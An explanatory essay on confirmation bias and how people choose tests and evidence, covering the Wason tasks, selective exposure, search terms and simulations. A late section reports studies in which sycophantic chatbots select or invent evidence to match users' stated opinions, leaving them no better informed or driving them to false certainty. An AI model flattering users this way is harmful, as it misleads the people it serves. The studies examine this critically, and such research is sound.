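A much simpler explanation is that people pick whichever cards the rule mentions. Oddly, this predicts that they will choose correctly when the rule is "If there is an A, then there is not a 2", because the correct cards are A and 2. Most people do get this rule right. In the studies that Oaksford and Chater reviewed, an average of 14.8 people chose the equivalent of the 2, compared with 4.7 for the other number.

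Oaksford and Chater reply that "not a 2" covers many numbers, so it isn't rare, and under their model the 2 is then the informative card to turn over. They also cite experiments in which people no longer tended to choose the named cards once the wording made clear what "not an A" referred to. But the two explanations are hard to separate because people usually name the rarer thing.

The question is also a problem, because participants usually have to decide whether the rule is true of only the four cards in front of them. The 2 is then irrelevant, whatever is on its back. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a supplement to a later version of the meta-analysis, describes a suggestion by Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen that people may ignore this instruction and treat the cards as a sample from a larger set. That would explain why people choose the 2, and choosing it might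 be sensible elsewhere, but it would still be the wrong answer to the question.

Oaksford and Chater did not measure how rare properties are in everyday life. They argue that most words apply to only a minority of things, which fits what Navarro and Perfors later found about categories. They also cite estimates, based on people's judgements about causes, that people expect a cause to be present about 25% of the time and an effect about 27%. But putting those figures into their formulas makes the 7 card slightly more informative than the 2 card (0.14 bits against 0.13), so the estimates give their argument little support.

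Ragni and colleagues object instead that the model can't predict how many people will choose each combination of cards. They showed that the combinations matter by simulating people who chose each card independently. For the experiment with 351 participants, none of 10,000 simulations produced choices as regular as the real ones.

Ragni and colleagues prefer a theory from 1970, in which people start with the cards that the rule mentions and some then realise that counterexamples matter. The theory fits the frequencies well, but only with three adjustable numbers, one of which is the chance that someone fully realises that counterexamples matter. Kellen and Klauer reply, in a critique that appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask*, that the theory often fails to account for the data. After half a century, psychologists still disagree about why people don't choose the 7.

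### Why are social rules easier?

The drinking-age results in the last column of the first table are a more serious challenge. When the rule is "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is too young. If they can find the potential counterexample here, it seems odd to excuse them for missing it when the cards show letters and numbers.

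The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that humans have evolved an ability to detect cheaters. In a passage quoted by Cheng and Holyoak (1989), she describes a "look for cheaters" procedure, which draws attention to anyone who has taken a benefit and anyone who hasn't met the requirement for it. Fiddick et al. (2000) describe another specialised ability, for reducing risk in dangerous situations. Cheng and Holyoak think people instead learn general rules about permission and obligation from experience.

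Oaksford and Chater's reply doesn't depend on which of these is right. They follow Ken Manktelow and David Over, who pointed out that breaking a social rule doesn't make it false. Catching a 16-year-old with a beer doesn't change the drinking age. You are looking for offenders rather than testing a hypothesis, so the best check is the one most likely to find an offence you care about.

One model of the drinking-age task assigns 5 units to finding an offence and subtracts 0.1 for each card turned over. Checking the drinker is worth 1.20 units on average over a wide range of probabilities, and checking the young person is worth 1.03. Checking either of the other two people loses 0.1 units because neither can be breaking the rule.

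People's choices also change with what they want to find. Suppose a country admits anyone vaccinated against cholera. An immigration officer worries about unvaccinated people getting in, while a traveller worries about being vaccinated and still turned away. In several experiments with rules like this, participants chose different cards depending on whose side they took.

Kirby directly varied the consequences of mistakes. In a version with a drinking age of 21, 86% of participants checked a 19-year-old and 71% checked a four-year-old. When participants imagined they could lose their job for bothering an innocent customer, 81% still checked the 19-year-old, but only 39% checked the four-year-old. When they imagined they could lose it for missing an offender, the figures were 97% and 80%.

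The best evidence for the reply comes from an experiment in which Cosmides asked people to find out whether a social rule was in force. This gave them a hypothesis to test, and their choices looked much like those in the abstract task. Good performance on social rules therefore doesn't show that people try to refute hypotheses about familiar subjects. In the meta-analysis, only 29% of people chose the correct pair for everyday rules that aren't about what people must do.

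### Which measure do people follow?

Even if Oaksford and Chater are right, the four cards can't show that people are maximising information gain in particular. In the tripe example, ranking the four people by probability gain, the expected increase in your chance of guessing correctly, gives the same order as information gain, with scores of 0.45, 0.21, 0.05 and 0. To find out which measure people follow, researchers need cases where the measures rank the possible checks differently, like the earlier example of the specimen with a claw and an eye.

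Jonathan Nelson, Craig McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Experience Matters* (2010). Participants learned to tell species of plankton apart by classifying specimens and hearing whether they were right. They then chose which feature of a new specimen to look at. Probability gain predicted their choices better than information gain or impact did. However, people behaved differently when the researchers described the probabilities in words instead of letting them learn from experience.

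Preferring probability gain makes sense in this task because participants had to classify a specimen after seeing one feature. The effect of presentation also matters for the selection task, where people have no experience of the cards and have to guess how common the things on them are.

In Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan's *Active inference in concept learning*, 29 students saw some numbers between 1 and 100 that fitted a hidden rule. They could test one more number before guessing the rule. The researchers compared the students' choices with two strategies, one that picks the number with the highest expected information gain and one that picks the number most likely to fit the rule.

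When the examples were 81, 25, 4 and 36, 20 of the 29 students tested another square number. Both seeking information and seeking confirmation favoured that choice, so the result can't show which the students were doing. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 distinguish the two strategies better, because the rule is probably a range of numbers. Testing 21 will almost certainly get a yes, while testing a number just outside the examples, such as 25, gives more information about where the range ends. Most students tested a number just outside, and about a third tested one inside.

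That is modest evidence that people look for information, and Nelson and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their conclusion also depends on their assumption that the students gave a 60% probability to rules with exceptions, such as "multiples of 10 except 30". If people don't expect exceptions, they should be nearly certain that 49 fits the rule after seeing four square numbers, and testing it would tell them little. Information gain predicted the students' choices poorly under an earlier model of people's beliefs that had no such exceptions.

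### Do people adjust to how common the target is?

If people have a fixed habit of making positive tests, they should make them even when the target is common. *Adaptive information source selection during hypothesis testing* (Hendrickson, Perfors and Navarro, 2014) tested this with a game similar to Battleships. It analysed the choices of 501 people, who had to find five hidden rectangles on a grid of 400 squares. The rectangles covered between 10% and 90% of the grid, depending on the group.

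Players could ask for a random square inside one of the rectangles (a hit) or outside all of them (a miss), or choose a particular square to check. Hits are more informative when the rectangles are small, because few arrangements include any given square, and misses are more informative when the rectangles cover most of the grid.

People asked for fewer hits and more misses as the rectangles got bigger. Among requests for hits or misses, the share for hits fell by almost six percentage points for every ten-point increase in the percentage of the grid that the rectangles covered. But when they covered half of the grid, about 71% of these requests were still for hits, so people were adjusting an existing preference for positive evidence.

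People also adjusted their requests during the game. Early on, a random hit or miss can eliminate many arrangements, particularly if the rectangles are very small or very large. Later, when only a few similar arrangements remain, checking a square where they differ is more useful. Hendrickson and colleagues estimated the value of each kind of request from simulated arrangements and found that people most often made the more useful kind.

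When several things could be causing an effect, testing them in groups can be more informative than testing them one at a time. If one of 20 switches in a fuse box controls the bedroom light, you'll find it faster by turning on ten at once and seeing whether the light comes on. Science teachers nonetheless tell students to change one thing at a time, so that they know what caused the result.

Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *Testing one or multiple*, gave 30 people a box with six switches and a wheel. Half knew that only one switch worked and had to find it. For them, turning on three switches would provide 1 bit of information, and turning on one would provide 0.65 bits. The others knew that five switches worked and had to find the broken one. They had to test one switch at a time to learn anything, because the wheel would always spin if they turned on two or more.

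Fourteen of the 15 people looking for the broken switch tested switches one at a time, compared with four of the 15 looking for the working switch. Everyone who consistently tested several switches at once turned on exactly half of the remaining possibilities. The four people who tested one at a time when they could have halved the possibilities didn't lose much, because halving saves less than one test on average with six switches. Still, Coenen and colleagues found the same preference for testing one thing at a time across four experiments.

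### Where do the hypotheses come from?

These results seem hard to reconcile with how badly people do on the 2-4-6 task. One difference is that the people looking for switches and rectangles knew all the possibilities. The box had six switches, and any of them might be the one that mattered. Wason's students had to think of "increasing numbers" for themselves, and someone who hasn't thought of that rule has no particular reason to try 2, 4, 7.

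In a 2019 review, *Asking the Right Questions About the Psychology of Human Inquiry*, Anna Coenen, Jonathan Nelson and Todd Gureckis argue that models based on expected information gain have a general weakness. The models can rank questions once somebody has supplied the hypotheses, but they don't explain how people come up with hypotheses. Oaksford and Chater supplied two hypotheses, and Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan supplied nearly 56,000. The experiments therefore show that people can choose informative checks when they already have the possibilities in mind, which is a smaller achievement than discovering a rule.

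Their review also covers how people decide when to stop testing. People should stop once they know the answer, if not sooner. But in the experiment with the box, about a third of participants paid for at least one more test after their results had identified the switch. They may have wanted reassurance, or may not have worked out what their results implied.

Stopping before you are certain can also make sense, depending on what a test costs. Participants in that experiment had six tokens worth 50 cents each, paid one for every test, and kept the rest only if they named the right switch. Suppose you have two tokens left and two possible switches. If you guess, you have an even chance of keeping $1, so you keep 50 cents on average. If you pay for another test, you will know the answer and keep exactly 50 cents. The test gives you one bit of information however many tokens you have left, but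 it is worth paying for only if you have more than two.

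## What happens when evidence is selected to fit a belief?

Wason's students chose which triples to ask about, and Wason told them whether each one fitted his rule. A poor choice could waste a question, but the answer was still true. Outside the laboratory, people often choose their answers as well as their questions, for example by picking a newspaper or asking a friend who is likely to agree. Search engines and chatbots also make some of these choices for them.

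Suppose you think a rule is "even numbers going up in twos" when it is really "three even numbers". If you ask whether 8-10-12 fits, the answer is yes under both rules, so it doesn't help you tell them apart. But suppose a friend who knows the rule offers 8-10-12 as an example. With numbers from 1 to 100, 48 triples fit your rule and 125,000 fit the true one. If you assume the friend picked at random from all the triples that fit, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under your rule as under the true one, so you should become much more confident in your rule.

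If the friend picked 8-10-12 because it fits your idea, the triple is no evidence for your rule, because the friend would have picked one like it under either rule. The mistake is treating a skewed sample as a fair one. Positive testing doesn't require this mistake, but it can leave you with cases that you later misread in the same way.

### What people choose to read

Psychologists call people's preference for information that supports their beliefs selective exposure. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants in total. In a typical study, people made a decision or stated an opinion, then chose from a list of articles, half of which supported that decision or opinion. Hart and colleagues left out studies of positive testing, because positive tests can also produce answers that contradict a belief.

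On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations. In a choice between two articles, that means about 66% of people would pick the one that supports their view. The preference varied a lot between studies. It was 0.51 for issues connected to people's values, such as abortion, and 0.24 for other issues. When opposing information was more useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate, people preferred it by 0.39, although that figure comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis.

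People who were unsure of their view showed a stronger preference for information that agreed with them (0.45) than people who were confident (0.23). Hart and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people who doubt they can answer a challenge try to avoid it. The studies measured what people chose to see, not whether they ended up with false beliefs. Someone who reads only articles they agree with can still avoid false beliefs by taking into account how they chose the articles.

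### Is it better to consult a source that disagrees with you?

*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) shows that consulting sources that lean against your belief is a good remedy for one kind of bias but a bad one for another.

Suppose a hidden colour has a 70% chance of being green and a 30% chance of being orange, and you win money for guessing it. You can consult one of two sources, both of which are sometimes wrong.

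- The green-leaning source always reports green when the colour is green. When the colour is orange, it reports orange 60% of the time and green 40% of the time.
- The orange-leaning source always reports orange when the colour is orange. When the colour is green, it reports green 60% of the time and orange 40% of the time.

If you follow the green-leaning source, you will be right about every green case and 60% of the orange ones, which is 88% overall. With the orange-leaning source you can't do better than 72%, because a report of orange leaves the two colours almost equally likely. The source that leans towards your belief is better because it errs only in the rarer case and is always right when it contradicts you.

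The advice reverses when the sources never give false reports but sometimes report nothing. Suppose the green-leaning source reveals the colour 90% of the time when it is green and 60% of the time when it is orange, and the orange-leaning source has these rates swapped. With the orange-leaning source, you will be right 97% of the time overall, because the colour is very probably green when that source reports nothing. This falls to 93% with the green-leaning source, because it is harder to infer the colour when that source reports nothing.

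Charness and colleagues gave people choices of both kinds. Participants who always chose the source leaning towards the likelier colour were as common as those who chose the better source. About half as many always chose the source leaning the other way. Choosing the better source improved people's guesses about seven times as much as choosing the worse one.

The participants had no reason to care about the colours, and the probabilities changed too often for anyone to become attached to a belief. Many could explain the rule they were following and thought it was a good one. This suggests they misunderstood the problem rather than disliked being contradicted. It is also a reason not to replace "seek confirmation" with "seek contradiction", because someone who always seeks contradiction picks the worse source whenever the bias comes from false reports.

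When people care about the answer, their wishes can also affect which sources they choose. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports that participants preferred sources biased towards good news, probably because they enjoyed the good news rather than because they trusted those sources more.

### Looking again after making a choice

In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022), people made a trivial decision about which of two briefly shown patches had more dots. They then had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, before making a final choice. Comparing the patches requires a good look at both, but the 28 people in the analysis spent longer on the one they had chosen, especially when they were confident. The more their looking time favoured that patch, the less likely they were to change their minds.

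People may have looked at a patch more because they still preferred it, so this doesn't show that the looking made them stick to their choice. In one session of a second experiment, with data from 18 people, the researchers controlled the viewing times. In two-thirds of those trials, they showed one patch for three times as long as the other, and the extra time had no detectable effect on the final choice.

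Kaanders and colleagues conclude that lopsided evidence affects people's later choices when they have selected it themselves. But the same result could occur if how long people looked at each option mostly reflected their existing preferences. People were about as accurate when they controlled the viewing times as when the researchers did, so there is no clear sign that selecting lopsided evidence did any harm.

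Higher confidence was associated with more bias in the dot study but with less bias in the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues. Participants in the dot study had no opinion to defend, so the two results may reflect different processes.

### Can favouring confirming evidence help?

People can also show bias in interpretation by discounting contrary evidence after seeing it. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* describes brain recordings from people who judged where a series of visual signals was coming from. Their brains precisely encoded signals that contradicted an earlier choice, but those signals had little influence on their final estimates.

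Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, used simulations to find out when such discounting is harmful. Each simulated agent made a decision based on one noisy observation, received another and then decided again. The agents worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a decision is right, which lets them combine independent observations by adding:

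Final log-odds = log-odds from the first observation + weight × log-odds from the second

An unbiased agent always uses a weight of 1. A biased agent uses 1 + b if the new observation supports its decision and 1 − b if it doesn't, where b is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. Rollwage and Fleming also simulated an agent whose bias depended on its confidence, rising from zero at 50% confidence to full strength at 100%.

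Suppose the first observation gives log-odds of 1 in favour of the decision, which is about 73% confidence, and the second gives 1.5 against it. The unbiased agent gets a total of −0.5 and changes its decision. With b at 0.5, the biased agent counts the new observation at half strength, gets +0.25 and keeps its decision. If the bias depends on confidence, the new observation's weight is about 0.77 and the total is about −0.15, so the agent changes its decision.

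At high strengths, the fixed bias reduced accuracy from 85% to about 77%. The bias that depended on confidence did much less harm. An agent with this bias was even two or three percentage points more accurate than the unbiased agent, but only when its confidence drew on extra information that had not gone into its first decision. It was then less confident when it had made a mistake, which left it open to correction.

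However, the unbiased agent in that comparison did not use the extra information. An agent that combined all the information by Bayes' rule would do at least as well as the biased one, so the benefit came from the information, not from the bias. The simulation also concerns how to weigh evidence that has already arrived, so it doesn't show that anyone should look for confirming evidence.

### Narrow search terms

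Someone who types "caffeine health risks" into a search engine will mostly get pages about risks. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this pattern with 9,906 people.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, then wrote a search term to learn more. The terms leaned slightly towards their beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Depending on the topic, only 9% to 34% of the terms leaned in either direction, and the rest were neutral. When 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation between their beliefs and search terms was 0.34. Only 8% said they had wanted to confirm what they already believed.

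Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random, so that some people searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs shifted apart in the direction of their search terms, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations across six topics. When people with different search terms about caffeine were unknowingly shown identical results, their beliefs did not differ, so the pages had caused the difference, not the wording of the search. Answers from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) had a similar effect of about 0.5 standard deviations for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though they acknowledged the opposing view.

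Assigned search terms exaggerate the effect of ordinary searches, because most people choose neutral terms. In a more realistic test, 751 people searched for information about caffeine using either their own term or "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards when people used their own terms, and a 0.55-point difference when they used the balanced term. The reduction was statistically significant but small.

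Leung and Urminsky also tested remedies. Having people make a second search didn't help, but asking them to imagine the results of the opposite search before they began roughly halved the effect of an assigned term. Broadening the results had an effect without requiring users to do anything. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects thinking, and those who received deliberately balanced answers formed a more favourable view than those who received narrow ones. They rated the two kinds of answer as about equally useful and relevant. The study shows that broader answers can change beliefs, but not that the new beliefs were more accurate.

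A search can also correct a false belief even when the searcher is trying to confirm it. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports that searching online reduced belief in a piece of misinformation on average. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for confirmation. Perhaps even their biased searches turned up many pages that contradicted the claim.

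### When a chatbot chooses the examples

A language model can produce new text to match whatever its user believes, whereas a search engine can only return pages that exist. Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how examples from a sycophantic model would affect someone who reasons perfectly but assumes that the examples are a fair sample.

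Suppose a bag contains either 90% red balls or 50% red balls. You give a probability of 0.6 to the bag being 90% red, but it is actually 50% red. An honest assistant draws a ball, tells you its colour and puts it back. By Bayes' rule, your probability rises to 0.73 if the ball is red and falls to 0.23 if it is not. Each happens half the time, so your probability after one draw averages 0.48, which is closer to the truth than 0.6.

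A sycophantic assistant asks what you think is in the bag and draws from an imaginary bag that matches your answer. Suppose 100 users share your beliefs, and 60 of them say "90% red" while 40 say "50% red". The chance that a user hears "red" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. Users who hear "red" then give the 90% red bag a probability of 0.73, and the rest give it 0.23. The average is 0.74 × 0.73 + 0.26 × 0.23, which is 0.6 again, so the users have learned nothing on average.

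Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. If P(h) is a user's probability for hypothesis h before seeing an example d, then:

Average probability of h afterwards = sum over each d of P(d) × [P(d given h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)] = P(h)

The bracket is Bayes' rule. The P(d) inside it is how likely the user thinks the example is, and the P(d) in front is how often the assistant gives it. The two cancel because the assistant generates examples from the user's own beliefs, which makes them equal. With an honest assistant they can differ, so the examples can move the user's beliefs toward the truth.

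Individual users become more certain, although the average stays the same. If a user keeps saying "90% red", nine out of ten reports will be "red", and the user will eventually be almost sure. If all 100 users stick to their first answers, about 60 will become almost certain of the wrong answer and 40 of the right one.

The average stays at 0.6 only because users state each possibility with a probability equal to their belief in it. If they all stated the more likely one, the average would rise to 0.68 after one report, which is further from the truth.

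### The experiment with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a modified 2-4-6 task, in which 557 people interacted with an AI agent running GPT-5.1. The target rule was "all three numbers must be even", rather than Wason's "increasing numbers", and participants could not propose their own triples. They saw 2, 4, 6, stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The agent then gave them another triple, and they repeated these steps until they had stated a hypothesis three times.

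One group's agent took triples from a list of random even numbers. A second group's agent was instructed to give triples that fitted the true rule but broke the participant's hypothesis, such as 2, 8, 14 for someone who suspected "going up in twos". A third group's agent was instructed to give triples that fitted both, such as 8, 10, 12. The unmodified chatbot had no instructions about which triples to choose.

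| How the agent chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the agent had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about triples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The discovery rates are based on the 504 people who gave a final hypothesis.

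People who used the unmodified chatbot did about as badly as people who used the one told to confirm their ideas. Both chatbots made people more confident, although more than 90% of those people were wrong. Batista and Griffiths infer that the unmodified chatbot was also choosing examples to fit people's hypotheses. That is plausible, but counting how often it did so would be more direct evidence.

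The experiment provides much weaker support for seeking refutation. The difference between disconfirming and confirming examples was not statistically significant (p = 0.143), so it may have been due to chance. Disconfirming examples did make people less confident, which was appropriate because most people were wrong.

Random examples probably worked better because they challenged other guesses as well as the current one. The triple 2, 8, 14 refutes "going up in twos" but still fits "increasing even numbers". Most random triples refute both guesses because they are not in increasing order.

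People were also more likely to drop out when the examples were random, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming examples. If the people who dropped out were the most confused, the 29.5% figure is somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference from the unmodified chatbot.

The experiment shows the value of a fair supply of examples, not of a way of searching, because nobody in it chose their own tests. It doesn't show that people should test random triples. The "random" examples came from among those that fit the rule, and only someone who already knows the rule can draw from that set. A participant who proposed random triples would have heard "no" about seven times in eight.

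### Can a chatbot mislead an ideal reasoner?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations to try to explain why some people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after talking to chatbots at length. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

In the simulation, a user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round, the user says "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match their current belief. The chatbot receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. If it replies impartially, it passes on one of them at random. If it replies sycophantically, it gives whatever evidence best supports the user's stated opinion, even if that evidence is false. The user assumes every reply is impartial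 and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds between a user and a chatbot for each rate of sycophancy. Each reply multiplied or divided the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so the user needed 12 more misleading replies than correct ones to become 99% sure of this false claim. Users almost never reached 99% confidence with an impartial chatbot, but they did so significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, users reached it in half of conversations. The replies then carried no information about the real evidence, and users became sure of one answer or the other depending on the opinion they stated first.

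A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less harm to these users, because its inventions did not follow their opinions. Restricting a sycophantic chatbot to true evidence also reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports this, so a chatbot that always picks true evidence that supports the user's view can mislead that often, compared with 40% of the time for an impartial one.

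Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. False certainty became much rarer, and it was less common with very sycophantic chatbots than with moderately sycophantic ones, because users could easily detect heavy sycophancy. Users who have an accurate model of the chatbot and start at 50% confidence in a false claim can reach 99% at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they consider possible.

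For these informed users, a chatbot that selected from true evidence was more misleading than one that made evidence up. Chandra and colleagues think that selecting evidence leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing it.

Real people are unlikely to make such accurate corrections. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports that repeating an argument swayed people's judgements, sometimes even after they were warned about repetition. Broadening the evidence, as Leung and Urminsky did with their chatbot, avoids relying on users to work out what is missing.

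## Which rule for choosing tests works best in simulations?

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, a chatbot picked the examples. Researchers can use computer simulations to compare ways for learners to choose their own tests, because the programmer knows the truth and can give every learner the same problem many times.

### A program that guesses number rules

Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, built a program that plays a guessing game with the numbers from 0 to 100. A hidden rule, such as "multiples of 4", covers some of the numbers. The program tests one number at a time and has up to 50 tests to find the rule. It works like this:

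1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposes rules as short pieces of Python code. The program discards any that don't run or that conflict with earlier answers.
2. The program gives each remaining rule a weight, which serves as its probability.
3. It chooses a number and learns whether the hidden rule covers it.
4. It drops every rule that predicted the wrong answer. If too few are left, the language model proposes more, and the program weighs them all again.

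The weights follow Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours simple code:

Weight = simplicity of the code × (1 ÷ how many numbers the rule covers)^(number of yeses so far)

Chari and Pattanaik compared three ways of choosing the number in step 3. One version picked the number with the highest expected information gain, calculated from the current weights. Another made positive tests, picking any number that fitted its leading rule. The third picked randomly from the untested numbers. The table shows how many rounds each version needed, with a dash if it failed.

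| Difficulty | Hidden rule | Information gain | Positive tests | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Square numbers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | Multiples of 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Easy | Odd numbers | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Easy | Powers of 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Medium | Multiples of 3 or 7 | 8 | – | 13 |
| Medium | Odd multiples of 3 | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| Medium | Numbers ending in 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
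| Hard | Digits add up to less than 8 | 43 | – | – |
| Hard | Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 31 | – | 41 |
| Hard | One less than a prime | – | – | – |
| Hard | Twice a square, minus 2 | – | – | – |

Information gain came first on three of the four medium rules and tied with random choice on the fourth. Positive testing never found "multiples of 3 or 7". Chari and Pattanaik say it tended to settle on a rule that was too narrow, as Wason's students did. A program whose current guess is "multiples of 3" can make 34 positive tests and get a yes every time without ever trying 14, which also fits the rule.

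On the easy rules, positive testing beat information gain every time. Chari and Pattanaik attribute this to what they call a support-mismatch trap. An informative answer eliminates many of the current rules, and the language model then has to replace them with rules that fit a difficult set of answers. It often proposes code that is invalid or far too specific. Positive tests eliminate fewer rules, so the program relies less on new proposals. Chari and Pattanaik suggest that confirmation bias may therefore be a sensible adaptation for a thinker who struggles to think of hypotheses.

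The last column of the table weakens that conclusion, because random choice did at least as well as positive testing on all twelve rules, including the four easy ones. If the trap is real, it is a reason to avoid the most informative tests on easy problems, but not to prefer positive ones. Chari and Pattanaik also propose starting with positive tests and switching to informative ones when progress stalls, much as Tweney proposed for people. They didn't test this, and by their own figures random tests would be at least as good a way to start.

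### How much can twelve rows show?

Chari and Pattanaik don't report margins of error or how many runs each figure is based on. They print a few runs step by step, and the lengths of those runs match the table exactly, so each figure may come from a single run. Because the language model's proposals vary from run to run, a difference between two rounds and four could easily be due to chance.

The shortest runs are especially hard to interpret. The printed runs include a final round in which the program makes no test, so a figure of 2 seems to mean one test. Only seven of the 101 numbers are powers of 2, so one random test will get a "no" about 93% of the time, which leaves a vast number of rules possible. A program that names the right rule after one such test has mostly guessed it. In the printed runs for this rule, "powers of 2" was already the leading guess before any test, at 59%.

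The version that used information gain may also have performed poorly because it updated its confidence incorrectly. In the printed runs for "multiples of 4", it started out 83% confident of the right rule. It tested 64 and then 32, got a yes both times, and became practically certain of "powers of 2". Both rules predict a yes for both numbers, so the answers should not have favoured either rule.

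The weights are probably part of the problem. They are higher for rules that cover few numbers, which makes sense if somebody is drawing examples at random from the hidden rule. "Powers of 2" covers seven numbers and "multiples of 4" covers 26, so each yes can multiply the odds of "powers of 2" over "multiples of 4" by about 3.7. But the program had chosen 64 and 32 itself, so it was a mistake to weight them as random examples, just as it would be for a person to treat a friend's hand-picked 8-10-12 as random.

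The version that made positive tests started with the wrong rule, "powers of 2". It tested 1, got a no and dropped the rule immediately. It won because a positive test refuted its first guess, a possibility Wetherick raised in 1962.

It is also unclear what counted as finding a rule. Chari and Pattanaik say that a run ended when the program was 95% confident, but the run in which the program became certain of "powers of 2" continued until the program corrected itself. The simulation usefully shows that the best test in theory can be a poor one for a particular program, but it is too small to rank the three strategies.

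### Scientists in an artificial world

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, reports a much larger simulation, in which groups of artificial scientists study an artificial world. The paper came out as a preprint in 2022, and according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), the journal *Collective Intelligence* published a version in February 2026.

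Each case in this world is a list of 20 or 100 measurements. You can think of it as an alien with a height, a weight, a memory score and so on. The aliens form 2, 10 or 30 clusters, and how the measurements are related varies between clusters.

A scientist's theory is a small neural network called an autoencoder. It compresses each alien's measurements into three or six numbers, then reconstructs the full list from them. It can do this well only if it has learned which measurements are related. The theory's error is the difference between the reconstructed measurements and the actual ones.

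In each experiment, a scientist fixes one measurement, for example by asking for an alien about two metres tall, and records the others. The scientist then retrains the network on all the data collected so far. Groups of five or ten scientists also share data or theories, and they stop when they have 300 observations between them.

Dubova and colleagues gave each group of simulated scientists one strategy for choosing experiments. They measured the groups' errors on the data each group had collected, which is all that real scientists can see, and on 10,000 random cases from the whole simulated world. The table shows how each strategy's average error differed from that of random choice in the preprint's 9,060 simulations, in the simulation's own units. A minus sign means a smaller error than random choice.

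| Strategy | Where the scientist looks next | Error on own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Near a case that the theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |
| Falsify | Near a case that the theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Settle disagreements | Near a case where two scientists' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
| Seek novelty | Far from all earlier cases | +158 | +262 |
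| Choose at random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |

In the simulations, scientists who chose experiments at random, ignoring their theories, did better than those who tried to confirm or falsify them. Those who tried to confirm their theories did worst, although they appeared to be the most successful. Those who tried to falsify their theories had about half as much extra error. Two mixed strategies, which combined disagreement with confirmation or falsification, also did worse than random choice.

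### Why did random choice win?

A simpler example shows how choosing cases can create a false sense of success. Suppose you find a car's braking distance in metres by dividing its speed in km/h by ten and squaring the result. The car needs 4 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 100 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but your theory can only describe the relationship between speed and distance as a straight line.

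If you measure braking distances only at speeds up to 20 km/h, the best straight line will be within 0.7 metres of every measurement. Your theory will seem excellent, but it will predict a braking distance of about 19 metres at 100 km/h. If you test speeds spread evenly between 0 and 100 km/h, the best line will be wrong by up to 17 metres. This theory will look much worse, but it will predict about 83 metres at 100 km/h, which is far closer to the truth.

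Simulated scientists who tried to confirm their theories collected common kinds of cases, but the cases were too similar to each other. Those who sought novelty collected widely varied cases, but many were unusual. Random choice produced cases that were both varied and reasonably typical.

Falsification also made theories look better than they were, probably because the scientists kept returning to the area around an old failure. Each time, they retrained the network on what they found there, so it learned to handle that area while they neglected others.

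Across all the simulations, groups of scientists with smaller errors on their own data tended to have smaller errors on the whole world too. Errors on their own data were misleading only when Dubova and colleagues compared strategies, because a strategy could look successful by collecting easier cases.

Dubova and colleagues also tried conditions that should have helped the other strategies. They expected novelty seeking to win when scientists had very few observations, but it never did, and random choice was clearly ahead after about 60 observations. They also thought a good theory might make theory-driven experiments more useful, so they first trained each scientist on up to 100 random cases, but the ranking stayed the same. These checks added about 13,000 simulations, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the results. The main question is how well the simulation represents science.

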